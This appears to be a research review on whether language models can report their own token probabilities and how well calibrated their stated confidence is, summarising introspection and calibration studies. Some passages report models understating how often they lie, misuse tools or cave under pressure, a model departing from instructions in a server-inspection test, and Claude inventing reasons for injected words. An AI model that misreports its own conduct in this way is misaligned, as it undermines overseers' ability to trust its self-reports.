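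Kirchhof and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to write good summaries without sampling, using 10,000 examples produced by the sampling method. After twenty passes through summaries of Natural Questions answers, the model's score on those questions had improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On new questions from the same dataset it improved only from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98. The model had apparently learned the style of a good summary and memorised particular cases. Training it to prefer the summaries over greedy answers didn't help either. These results are more discouraging than the prompting results because poor prompt wording can't explain them, though they cover only one fairly small model and a limited set of training methods. Finding out whether a network has any access to its own probabilities takes other kinds of experiment.

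The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of tests on the strongest models. SelfReflect tested only open-weight models, which were well behind the best systems even when the paper came out, so newer models might describe their own answers better. The closest evidence on more recent commercial models is the server test, which measures a related but different ability. Gemini 3.5 Flash was far stronger than any model in the SelfReflect experiments, yet it inspected one server in a thousand calls, when following the instructions would have meant inspecting about 250.

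## Can a model read its own probabilities?

In the SelfReflect tests, models listed alternatives that didn't match their behaviour. Either they lacked access to the relevant information, or they had it and didn't use it. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on what a network keeps after it produces a token.

### What the network keeps

Today's chatbots run on transformers, networks that process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, at that token's position. At the last position, the final layer's activations give the logits. Software outside the network then draws a token and passes only that token back to the network. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.83 and "Sydney" 0.11, and the software draws "Canberra", the network receives that word but neither probability.

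The activations at earlier positions remain available through attention, a mechanism that lets each layer take in information from the activations that entered the same layer at every earlier position. No layer can access the final output that gave the logits, though the top layers can access activations close to it. But information that appears only near the top of the stack at one position can reach only the top layers at later positions, which leaves few layers to turn it into a sentence.

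A question like "What else might you have said?" therefore starts a new computation. The model may answer from general knowledge of the subject or of how AI systems tend to behave, rerun the original question to work out what it would say, or use traces that the earlier computation left in the activations. Only the last method uses information from the earlier computation, although an accurate rerun would be just as useful to someone who wants the probabilities.

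A model's activations depend only on the text and the network's parameters, so they contain no separate record of the sampling. If a user pastes in an answer as though the model had written it, the network computes the same activations as if it had sampled those tokens itself. At most, it can recover how well the answer matches its own predictions.

### The test for privileged access

An accurate self-report isn't enough to show introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. On their definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than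 an outsider could with the same or less computation. In practice, researchers test whether a model predicts itself better than another model with the same evidence can predict it, an advantage they call privileged access.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. They counted correct answers as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. In reply, Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, but varied the kind of sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They also judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models judged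 it.

Temperature is especially hard for a model to report because software applies it after the network has finished. The network's only evidence of it is the words that were drawn. Probabilities come directly from the activations, so a model that can't report its temperature may still be able to report its probabilities.

### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known positive result is from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number. Asking for the answer itself would have been too easy, since the model could ignore the hypothetical and just respond. They also didn't let the models write out any reasoning.

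Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on types of prompt that neither had seen in training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
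|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, so the result can't come from one model being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

In one experiment, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself reflect the probabilities of its answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" in 70% of runs and "e" in 30%. The researchers sampled both kinds of answer 20 times per prompt. On a task like this one, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between the two distributions from 23.0 to 8.7, while a different model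 trained to predict Llama had a gap of 21.3. Llama's predictions also matched its behavior for the second and third most likely letters, even though the training examples contained only its top answers and not the probabilities of the others.

The network involves no chance until the software draws a token, so it can't pick an animal at random and then read off the letter. To give "a" a probability of 0.7, it has to combine the probabilities of "cat" and "bat" in a single pass, which suggests that it can work with several candidate answers at once. But the model never wrote "70%", so the researchers had to ask many times to see the distribution. Anyone who can do that could measure the distribution of animals directly by asking for the animal instead.

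The ability was also narrow. The trained models couldn't beat the guessing baseline when asked about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models internally simulate their answer and then extract the property they were asked about. This would explain the failure, since a single pass can't simulate a whole review. A model also didn't always predict its own behavior better than another model could. When asked whether Llama would change its answer if challenged, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

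### Does similarity explain the advantage?

A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it could predict itself best without introspecting, just as people might guess a stranger's tastes better if the stranger had a similar upbringing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) presents a test that accounts for this similarity.

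Like Hu and Levy, they compared direct measurements with replies to questions. The direct measurement was a model's preference between two possible next words *w*₁ and *w*₂ after a context *C*:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C)$$

If the first word has a probability of 0.20 and the second 0.05, the difference between their log probabilities is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers computed the same difference for the model's two possible replies to a question about which word was better. If a model introspects, its replies should track its own word preferences more closely than they track those of a nearly identical model. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

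Song and colleagues found no sign of introspection in the models. A model's replies tracked the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, the replies tracked the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. This held for judgements about grammar and for word prediction in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. It also held when they looked only at the largest models.

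To someone who wants to know a model's probabilities, the size of the correlations matters more than which model's replies correlate best. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so the replies accounted for at most about 6% of the variation (0.25²). The researchers excluded sentence pairs on which nearly all models agreed, which makes the correlations lower than they would be for ordinary text. But the remaining pairs are the ones where a report about a particular model would tell a user something new.

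Song and colleagues argue that similarity may also explain the earlier positive result, since GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it on questions about the new behaviour. Similarity could explain this result too, because the changed model is more similar to itself than to its former version. Training a nearly identical model on the same examples would be a fairer test.

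The two findings are compatible because Song and colleagues tested models without further training, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no self-prediction before training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that each model has a better model of itself than others do, because it has access to its own learned concepts, but not as showing that it is explicitly aware of its own processing.

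Newer comparisons haven't settled the question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and in both cases the other model did as well as the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. But those other models all came from different families, so the similarity objection fully applies.

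### Forecasting an answer before reasoning

The problem is harder for reasoning models, because their answer distribution is a sum over many possible reasoning traces. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used ethical dilemmas with two options to test whether a model could forecast that distribution without writing any traces. They ran the model ten times with reasoning and averaged the probabilities it gave each option. Then they asked it, without reasoning, to predict what it would choose after reasoning. For comparison, they also had it answer the dilemma immediately.

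In GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer to the distribution after reasoning than the immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues say this definitively shows that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour. In their comparison, though, the measure of closeness leaves room for a simpler explanation. It was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

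The divergence is 0 when the forecast *q* equals the true distribution *p*, and it becomes large when *q* gives a low probability to something that happens often. Suppose a model chooses option A in 70% of runs after reasoning, but gives A a probability of 99% when it answers immediately. The divergence is then 0.78. A forecast of 50% for each option, which takes no self-knowledge, has a divergence of only 0.08. Even a forecast that wrongly favours B by 60% to 40% has a divergence of 0.18. A prompt could therefore greatly reduce the divergence just by making the model less certain.

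The researchers' own analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests something similar. The forecasting prompt spread the model's attention more evenly across the text, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the prompt may have helped the model think about the dilemma rather than about itself.

Naphade and colleagues also asked ten models to predict a specific word of their reply, from the first to the tenth, before writing it. Their scores ranged from 38% to 60%. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). But the other models hadn't been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, and the comparison didn't control for similarity.

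### Predicting rates of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they behave in a certain way across runs, rather than how likely they are to produce a single token. They used nine existing tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The twelve model configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. For each test, the researchers measured how often the behaviour occurred in many different conditions and correlated those rates with the model's predictions.

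| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Mentioning the model itself didn't help. With the exact questions, the average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own self-description did, and the average of other models' measured behaviour predicted it better still (0.53). Stronger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

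The results were poor partly because models understated how often they would behave badly. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. Asking about AI agents in general removed most of this understatement. Models might therefore report more accurately on questions where no answer reflects badly on them, such as which of several harmless answers they would give. But this bias can't fully explain the poor results, because models also made poor use of their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its measured rates in other conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records.

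### What a stated confidence draws on

Training a network to predict itself or comparing it with other networks gives only indirect evidence about what it reads. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internals instead. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to state its confidence as a category, such as "Almost certain". They wanted to find out whether the model assesses the answer only when it has to state its confidence or has already done so by the line break. At that point, the text has not yet mentioned confidence, and the model can't use text that comes later.

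The evidence favours the earlier assessment:

- Adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activations at the line break raised the confidence the model stated. Adding it one token later did nothing.
- Replacing the line-break activations with those from a question where the model had low confidence made it state lower confidence, although the text was unchanged.
- Preventing the position that produces the confidence rating from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. With a shorter prompt, preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21%.

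So the model does use a trace of earlier computation, but that trace isn't the answer's probability. Six measures based on logprobs together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Interfering with the position that produced the answer's first token did not change the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores an assessment of how well the answer fits the question and retrieves it later.

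This is the most direct evidence on whether models read their own probabilities, and it suggests that they mostly don't, at least when stating confidence. A pasted answer produces the same activations as one the model generated, so the stored assessment is a judgement about the answer in the text, whoever wrote it. That judgement can be useful, but it doesn't record how close the model came to giving a different answer. The researchers found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small. They haven't shown that larger commercial models work this way.

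In multiple-choice questions, the assessment seems to come earlier, probably because the options are in the prompt and the model can assess them before choosing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma's activations just before it answered already contained nearly all the information in both its stated confidence and a separate, calibrated confidence score. However, the two scores reflected partly different aspects of the same internal signal.

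### Injected concepts

Many of the best-known experiments on introspection don't concern probabilities. In Lindsey's main experiment, researchers at Anthropic added an artificial "thought" to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed one. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", they recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. A response counted as a success only if the model, before naming the concept, said it had detected a thought, because the injection alone might have made it talk about dust.

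Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The model thus had some access to changes in its activations that weren't visible in the text, though it missed most of them. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and the set-up wasn't explained, its response suggested real detection in just 2 of 50 trials.

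Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can read its own probabilities. The researchers put an unexpected word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Answering well requires estimating how likely the model was to produce the word. Claude normally called it an accident. But if the researchers injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have this effect. So the model seems to check a word against earlier activations that represent what it was going to say. This rough judgement about one word doesn't show that the model could report a numerical probability or name the other likely words.

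In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that experiments like these do not show introspection in a strong sense. They require evidence both that the model has privileged access to its own state and that it represents that state as its own. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be accurate without any self-monitoring. They therefore added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these for injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The models may be detecting that something is odd without detecting that someone has changed their activations.

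Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test more relevant to whether models know their alternatives. Earlier researchers had given models false evidence, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the layers favoured Paris or Rome. The models then had to predict, based on examples, which of three groups a case belonged to. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B got between 42% and 54% right, depending on the task, which looked like knowledge of their own competing answers. Singh's team trained simple classifiers that saw only the initial representations of two names, such as France and Rome, and nothing from the layers where the two answers competed. These classifiers did at least as well, at 48% to 57%, so the models could have been using clues in the names.

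Mechanistic studies have started to trace how models come to report injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found "gate" features that support a default denial, and other features that suppress these gates when a concept is present. Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked three open-weight models which position had changed. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A small set of attention components affected whether the models reported a change, and one or two others helped determine which position they named. Redirecting the latter to another position usually made the model name that position instead.

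This shows that an internal change can reach a verbal report through an identifiable route, but not that such a route exists for ordinary runner-up answers. Researchers add these patterns from outside, choose where and how strongly to add them, and sometimes select the concepts that work best. A runner-up answer such as "Sydney", at a probability of 0.11, is part of the network's normal activity and need not look unusual.

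### Candidates that never appear

Interpretability research has also found candidate words that logprobs and self-reports may not reveal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes. It wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that candidate, it wrote one ending in "habit" instead.

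Logprobs at the line break are for the first word of the second line, which is neither "rabbit" nor "habit". By the time the model reaches the last word, it has written the rest of the line to suit "rabbit", so "habit" may have almost no probability. If every run ends in "rabbit", repeated sampling won't reveal "habit" either.

Some of a model's internal representations may never affect its output. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the representation of that word was clearly present in the middle and later layers but had faded to its usual level by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on next-token probabilities. In older Claude 3 models, some of the representation remained in the final layer.

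A self-report could in principle mention such candidates, but only if the network has learned to put that part of its activity into words, and often it hasn't. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B read them. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier could already identify the altered sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of general training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

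Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found the same kind of gap in finished models. Eight open-weight models couldn't tell whether their activations had been altered (AUROC 0.5007), although classifiers could detect the changes in the two models where Ferrara calibrated their strength. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer carried some information about whether its activations had been altered (AUROC 0.647). A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. These experiments also used injections, but they show that a model can fail to report information its network contains, and that training can sometimes give it a way to do so.

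Researchers can also bypass the model's self-report by using a separate system to translate its activations into text, but these translations contain errors of their own. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) applied one such system to Qwen 2.5 7B as it read requests for short stories. A judge model extracted predictions from the translations, and 60.8% of them matched the story that Qwen then wrote. Some of the rest may have been real candidates that Qwen dropped, and others may have been translation errors, but comparing them with the finished story can't show which are which.

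## How well calibrated are the probabilities a model states?

A model that can't read its own token probabilities may still give useful numbers when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right. An assessment of how well the answer fits the question, like the one Kumaran and colleagues found inside Gemma, could be enough to produce them. Researchers can get a confidence score by asking the model for a probability or by computing one from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and early comparisons of the two methods gave opposite results.

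### Two early comparisons

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. Most of the companies didn't return token probabilities, so for their other measure they drew ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. This share is often described as the model's own probability, though it is an estimate from those ten answers.

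The table shows the ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on the science questions. Lower is better.

| Model | Agreement among ten answers | Stated probability, one guess | Stated probability, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

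Across all three datasets, the stated probability for a single guess was better calibrated than agreement between runs in 12 of 15 cases, and the version with four guesses was better in 14. So asking for alternatives helps, even if the list poorly describes what the model would say in other runs. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that people are less overconfident when they first consider how they might be wrong. Having the model reason step by step before stating a number didn't help.

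The stated probabilities were less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the trivia questions, a stated probability for one guess did this worse than agreement among ten answers for three of the five models.

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities were a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. They asked four models factual questions and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. For the token score, they averaged the answer's logprobs and counted the model as confident if the average passed a threshold. They then measured how often each kind of confidence matched the outcome, meaning that the model was confident and right or unconfident and wrong. Llama 2 7B's stated confidence matched in 45% of cases and its token score in 73%.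 For GPT-3.5, the figures were 53% and 67%.

This comparison gives the token score a large advantage, because Ni and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the match on a fifth of the same dataset. They made no similar adjustment to the models' use of "certain". Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so a rule that labelled every answer "uncertain" would have matched in 70% of cases, almost as often as the token score. Across the four models, the token score beat that rule by 2 to 10 percentage points.

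Ni and colleagues also calculated correlations with correctness, which need no threshold. The token score correlated more strongly than the model's words in three of the four models (0.35 against 0.19 in GPT-3.5, for example), but the words correlated more strongly in Mistral 7B. These correlations support their conclusion more convincingly, although a choice between two words can't express as much as a number.

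The two papers seem compatible. One compared stated numbers with repeated answers and looked mainly at calibration, while the other compared a yes-or-no judgement with logprobs and looked at something closer to ranking. A model's stated probabilities could be closer to the truth on average even if its token probabilities better distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

### What preference training does to token probabilities

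Tian and colleagues had reason to expect the token probabilities of chat models to be poorly calibrated. In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Tian and colleagues review earlier studies that found large models were well calibrated after this stage, at least with a temperature adjustment.

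Preference training changes the goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second network learns to score replies the way those people would, and the language model learns to produce replies with high scores. As Wagner and Abend point out, the reward applies to one reply at a time and not to a distribution of replies, so a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring one. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When this penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal result for a reply *y* with reward *r*(*y*) is

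$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the first answer's reward is higher by 3β. The odds in favour of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*³, or about 30. Its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.97, though the answer is no more likely to be right.

If this happened equally on every question, a higher temperature could undo it. But the difference in reward varies with the question and the style of the answers, so the training can also change which answers look most certain. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened both the calibration of Llama 70B's log-probabilities and how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

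### The same answers under different prompts

Even for one fixed model, the token probability of an answer varies with the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this affects comparisons between token probabilities and stated ones. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

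In each setting, the model first answered every question under Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed. They changed only the prompt, inserted the same answer after it and recomputed the token probabilities. Their token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

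| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

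The stated probabilities had an AUROC (the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) of 0.702. By this measure, they ranked answers much better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities read under the original prompt, even though the answers were the same. In all 20 settings, the token probabilities had a higher AUROC under the original prompt than after the bare question.

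Kim and Kang compared the two kinds of score by subtracting one's ECE or AUROC from the other's. They then measured how much this difference changed between the bare question and the original prompt.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap after the bare question | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Average change in the gap under the original prompt | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Settings where the change was statistically clear | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
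| Settings where the better score clearly switched | 8 | 8 |

The choice of prompt therefore matters about as much as the difference researchers were trying to measure. Under AUROC, 5 more settings switched, but the gaps were too small for Kim and Kang to rule out chance.

The ECE results are harder to interpret, because the token score's average ECE was almost the same in both prompts (0.309 and 0.308) even though individual settings changed a lot. The token score was usually too low after the bare question and always too high under the original prompt. If a model gets 70% of questions right, an average score of 0.15 is far too low and 0.73 is about right. If it gets 20% right, 0.15 is close and 0.73 is far too high. Which prompt makes token probabilities look calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The original prompt gave the better ECE in eight of the ten settings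 with accuracy above one half, and in none of the settings below one half.

Kim and Kang added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess, and the request for a probability made almost no difference. This is probably because a model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. After a bare question, a chat model puts much of its probability on the start of a full sentence, so the token score for "Paris" partly measures how likely the model is to answer in one word. When the prompt rules out full sentences, the score depends more on the answer itself. This would also explain why the effect mostly disappeared, except in Qwen3.5-9B, when the models chose among lettered options.

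The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5 72B. In the base versions of the five original models, which haven't had chat training, the effect on ECE was only about half as large and its direction was no longer consistent. That fits the idea that chat training makes token probabilities depend more on the instruction, but some base models ignored the requested format so often that Kim and Kang had to drop most of those models' answers.

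Ni and colleagues read their token probabilities under a prompt that asked for a short answer and a statement of certainty, which resembles the conditions where Kim and Kang found that token scores rank answers best. Their result would probably have been weaker after a bare question. Kim and Kang didn't test the repeated answers that Tian and colleagues used, so their results don't directly overturn Tian and colleagues' finding, but they limit how far it generalises. With the same prompt and smaller open-weight models, stated probabilities had an average ECE of 0.433, considerably worse than the token score under any of the three main prompts. In Tian and colleagues' own tests, the advantage of stated probabilities was also less consistent in Llama 2 than in the GPT models.

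When a model judges its own answers, it makes sense to read the token probabilities from the prompt that produced those answers. Read this way, token scores did better on both measures in these small models, by an average of 0.126 in ECE and 0.055 in AUROC. Kim and Kang tested no closed models and no models that reason before answering, and reasoning makes the final token probabilities much less informative.

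The probability a model states depends partly on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted chosen answers after "Guess:" and had the model fill in only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the standard form got a probability 0.114 higher than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. A correct answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer got the higher probability. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer a probability 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer, and about the same as the correct answer. The prompt did not identify which answer was the model's own. The model probably favoured that answer for the same reason it had originally given it.

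### Are token probabilities the wrong thing to measure?

Wagner and Abend would say that the comparison starts from a mistake. In their abstract for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they call putting probabilities in the output "the only theoretically sound method" of getting probabilities about the world from a language model. They are a little more cautious in the full paper, where they also allow for training a separate probability estimator.

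Their argument separates three distributions that a model's output could follow:

- **What people write.** Models describe bananas as green more often than they should, since people seldom bother to mention that a banana is yellow.
- **What the best reply would be.** As with the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, this is always the likeliest answer.
- **What is true.** This is the distribution that someone who asks for a probability usually wants.

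Wagner and Abend give the example of two models asked when the economist Mark Bils was born. Both give the same date, but one adds that it isn't sure. If no other date is more likely, both models should produce this date every time, so their token probabilities should be equally high even though one has more reason for doubt. Wagner and Abend therefore consider it "a category error" to call such high token probabilities a calibration failure. A written probability avoids this conflict, because the most accurate reply to "How likely is it?" is the correct probability.

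They apply the same reasoning to Hu and Levy's experiments on questions about the next word. If "are" is the most likely word after "The keys to the cabinet", an ideal model should continue the text with "are" about as often as real writing does, but should answer "are" nearly every time when asked which word is most likely. On this view, Hu and Levy were wrong to expect the same probabilities in both cases. That seems correct for an ideal model, but it doesn't explain why the questions also led to less accurate choices.

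The argument is weaker as practical advice. Token probabilities should match the chance of being correct in at least one common case, when a base model predicts the next token in a text that faithfully records outcomes. If the text is an exam followed by its answer key, the best probability to assign to "B" is the chance that the key lists B, which is also the chance that B is correct. Wagner and Abend's framework allows for this case, which may partly explain why models looked so well calibrated before preference training.

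Token probabilities can also be useful in models whose training did not reward calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The trained model's token probabilities were very poorly calibrated (ECE 0.36), but they helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.72). The probabilities the model stated did no better than chance at this (AUROC 0.50). A system that had to decide which answers to send to a human would have done far better with the token probabilities.

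But after similar training on maths problems, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52. This is closer to what Wagner and Abend's argument predicts for a model that has learned to commit fully to its best guess.

Wagner and Abend admit that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too, but argue that better training could fix this without changing the basic method. The strength of their argument depends on how well calibrated current models' stated probabilities are and on whether such training works.

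### Leading models in 2026

The widest published comparison comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, in which each model gives an answer and its confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a calibration error similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. As of August 2025, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 25.3% of questions right and had a calibration error of 50 points. By December 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

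Calibration error can fall without any improvement in self-assessment, so this may not be progress. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 80 points if it gets 10% of the questions right and 40 points if it gets half right. The published figures give an upper limit on a model's average confidence, which can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error. The table gives this limit for some models from a list of Scale's results dated 1 May 2026.

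| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |

Models with the same accuracy can differ a lot in calibration. The second entry on the December leaderboard got 46.5% right, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was only 20, so its average confidence was at most 67%.

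The test overstates how overconfident models are in general. It includes only questions that several leading models of the time failed (or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance on). This filter favors questions that seem easy but aren't. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on questions chosen because it failed them. Newer models probably share some of the older models' blind spots, so the filter probably makes them look more overconfident too.

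ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose their questions differently and got a much better picture of the same Gemini model. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They tested 15 models three times each and used the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better). Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875.

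Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, was the worst at 0.367. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting, and 0.121 with high effort.

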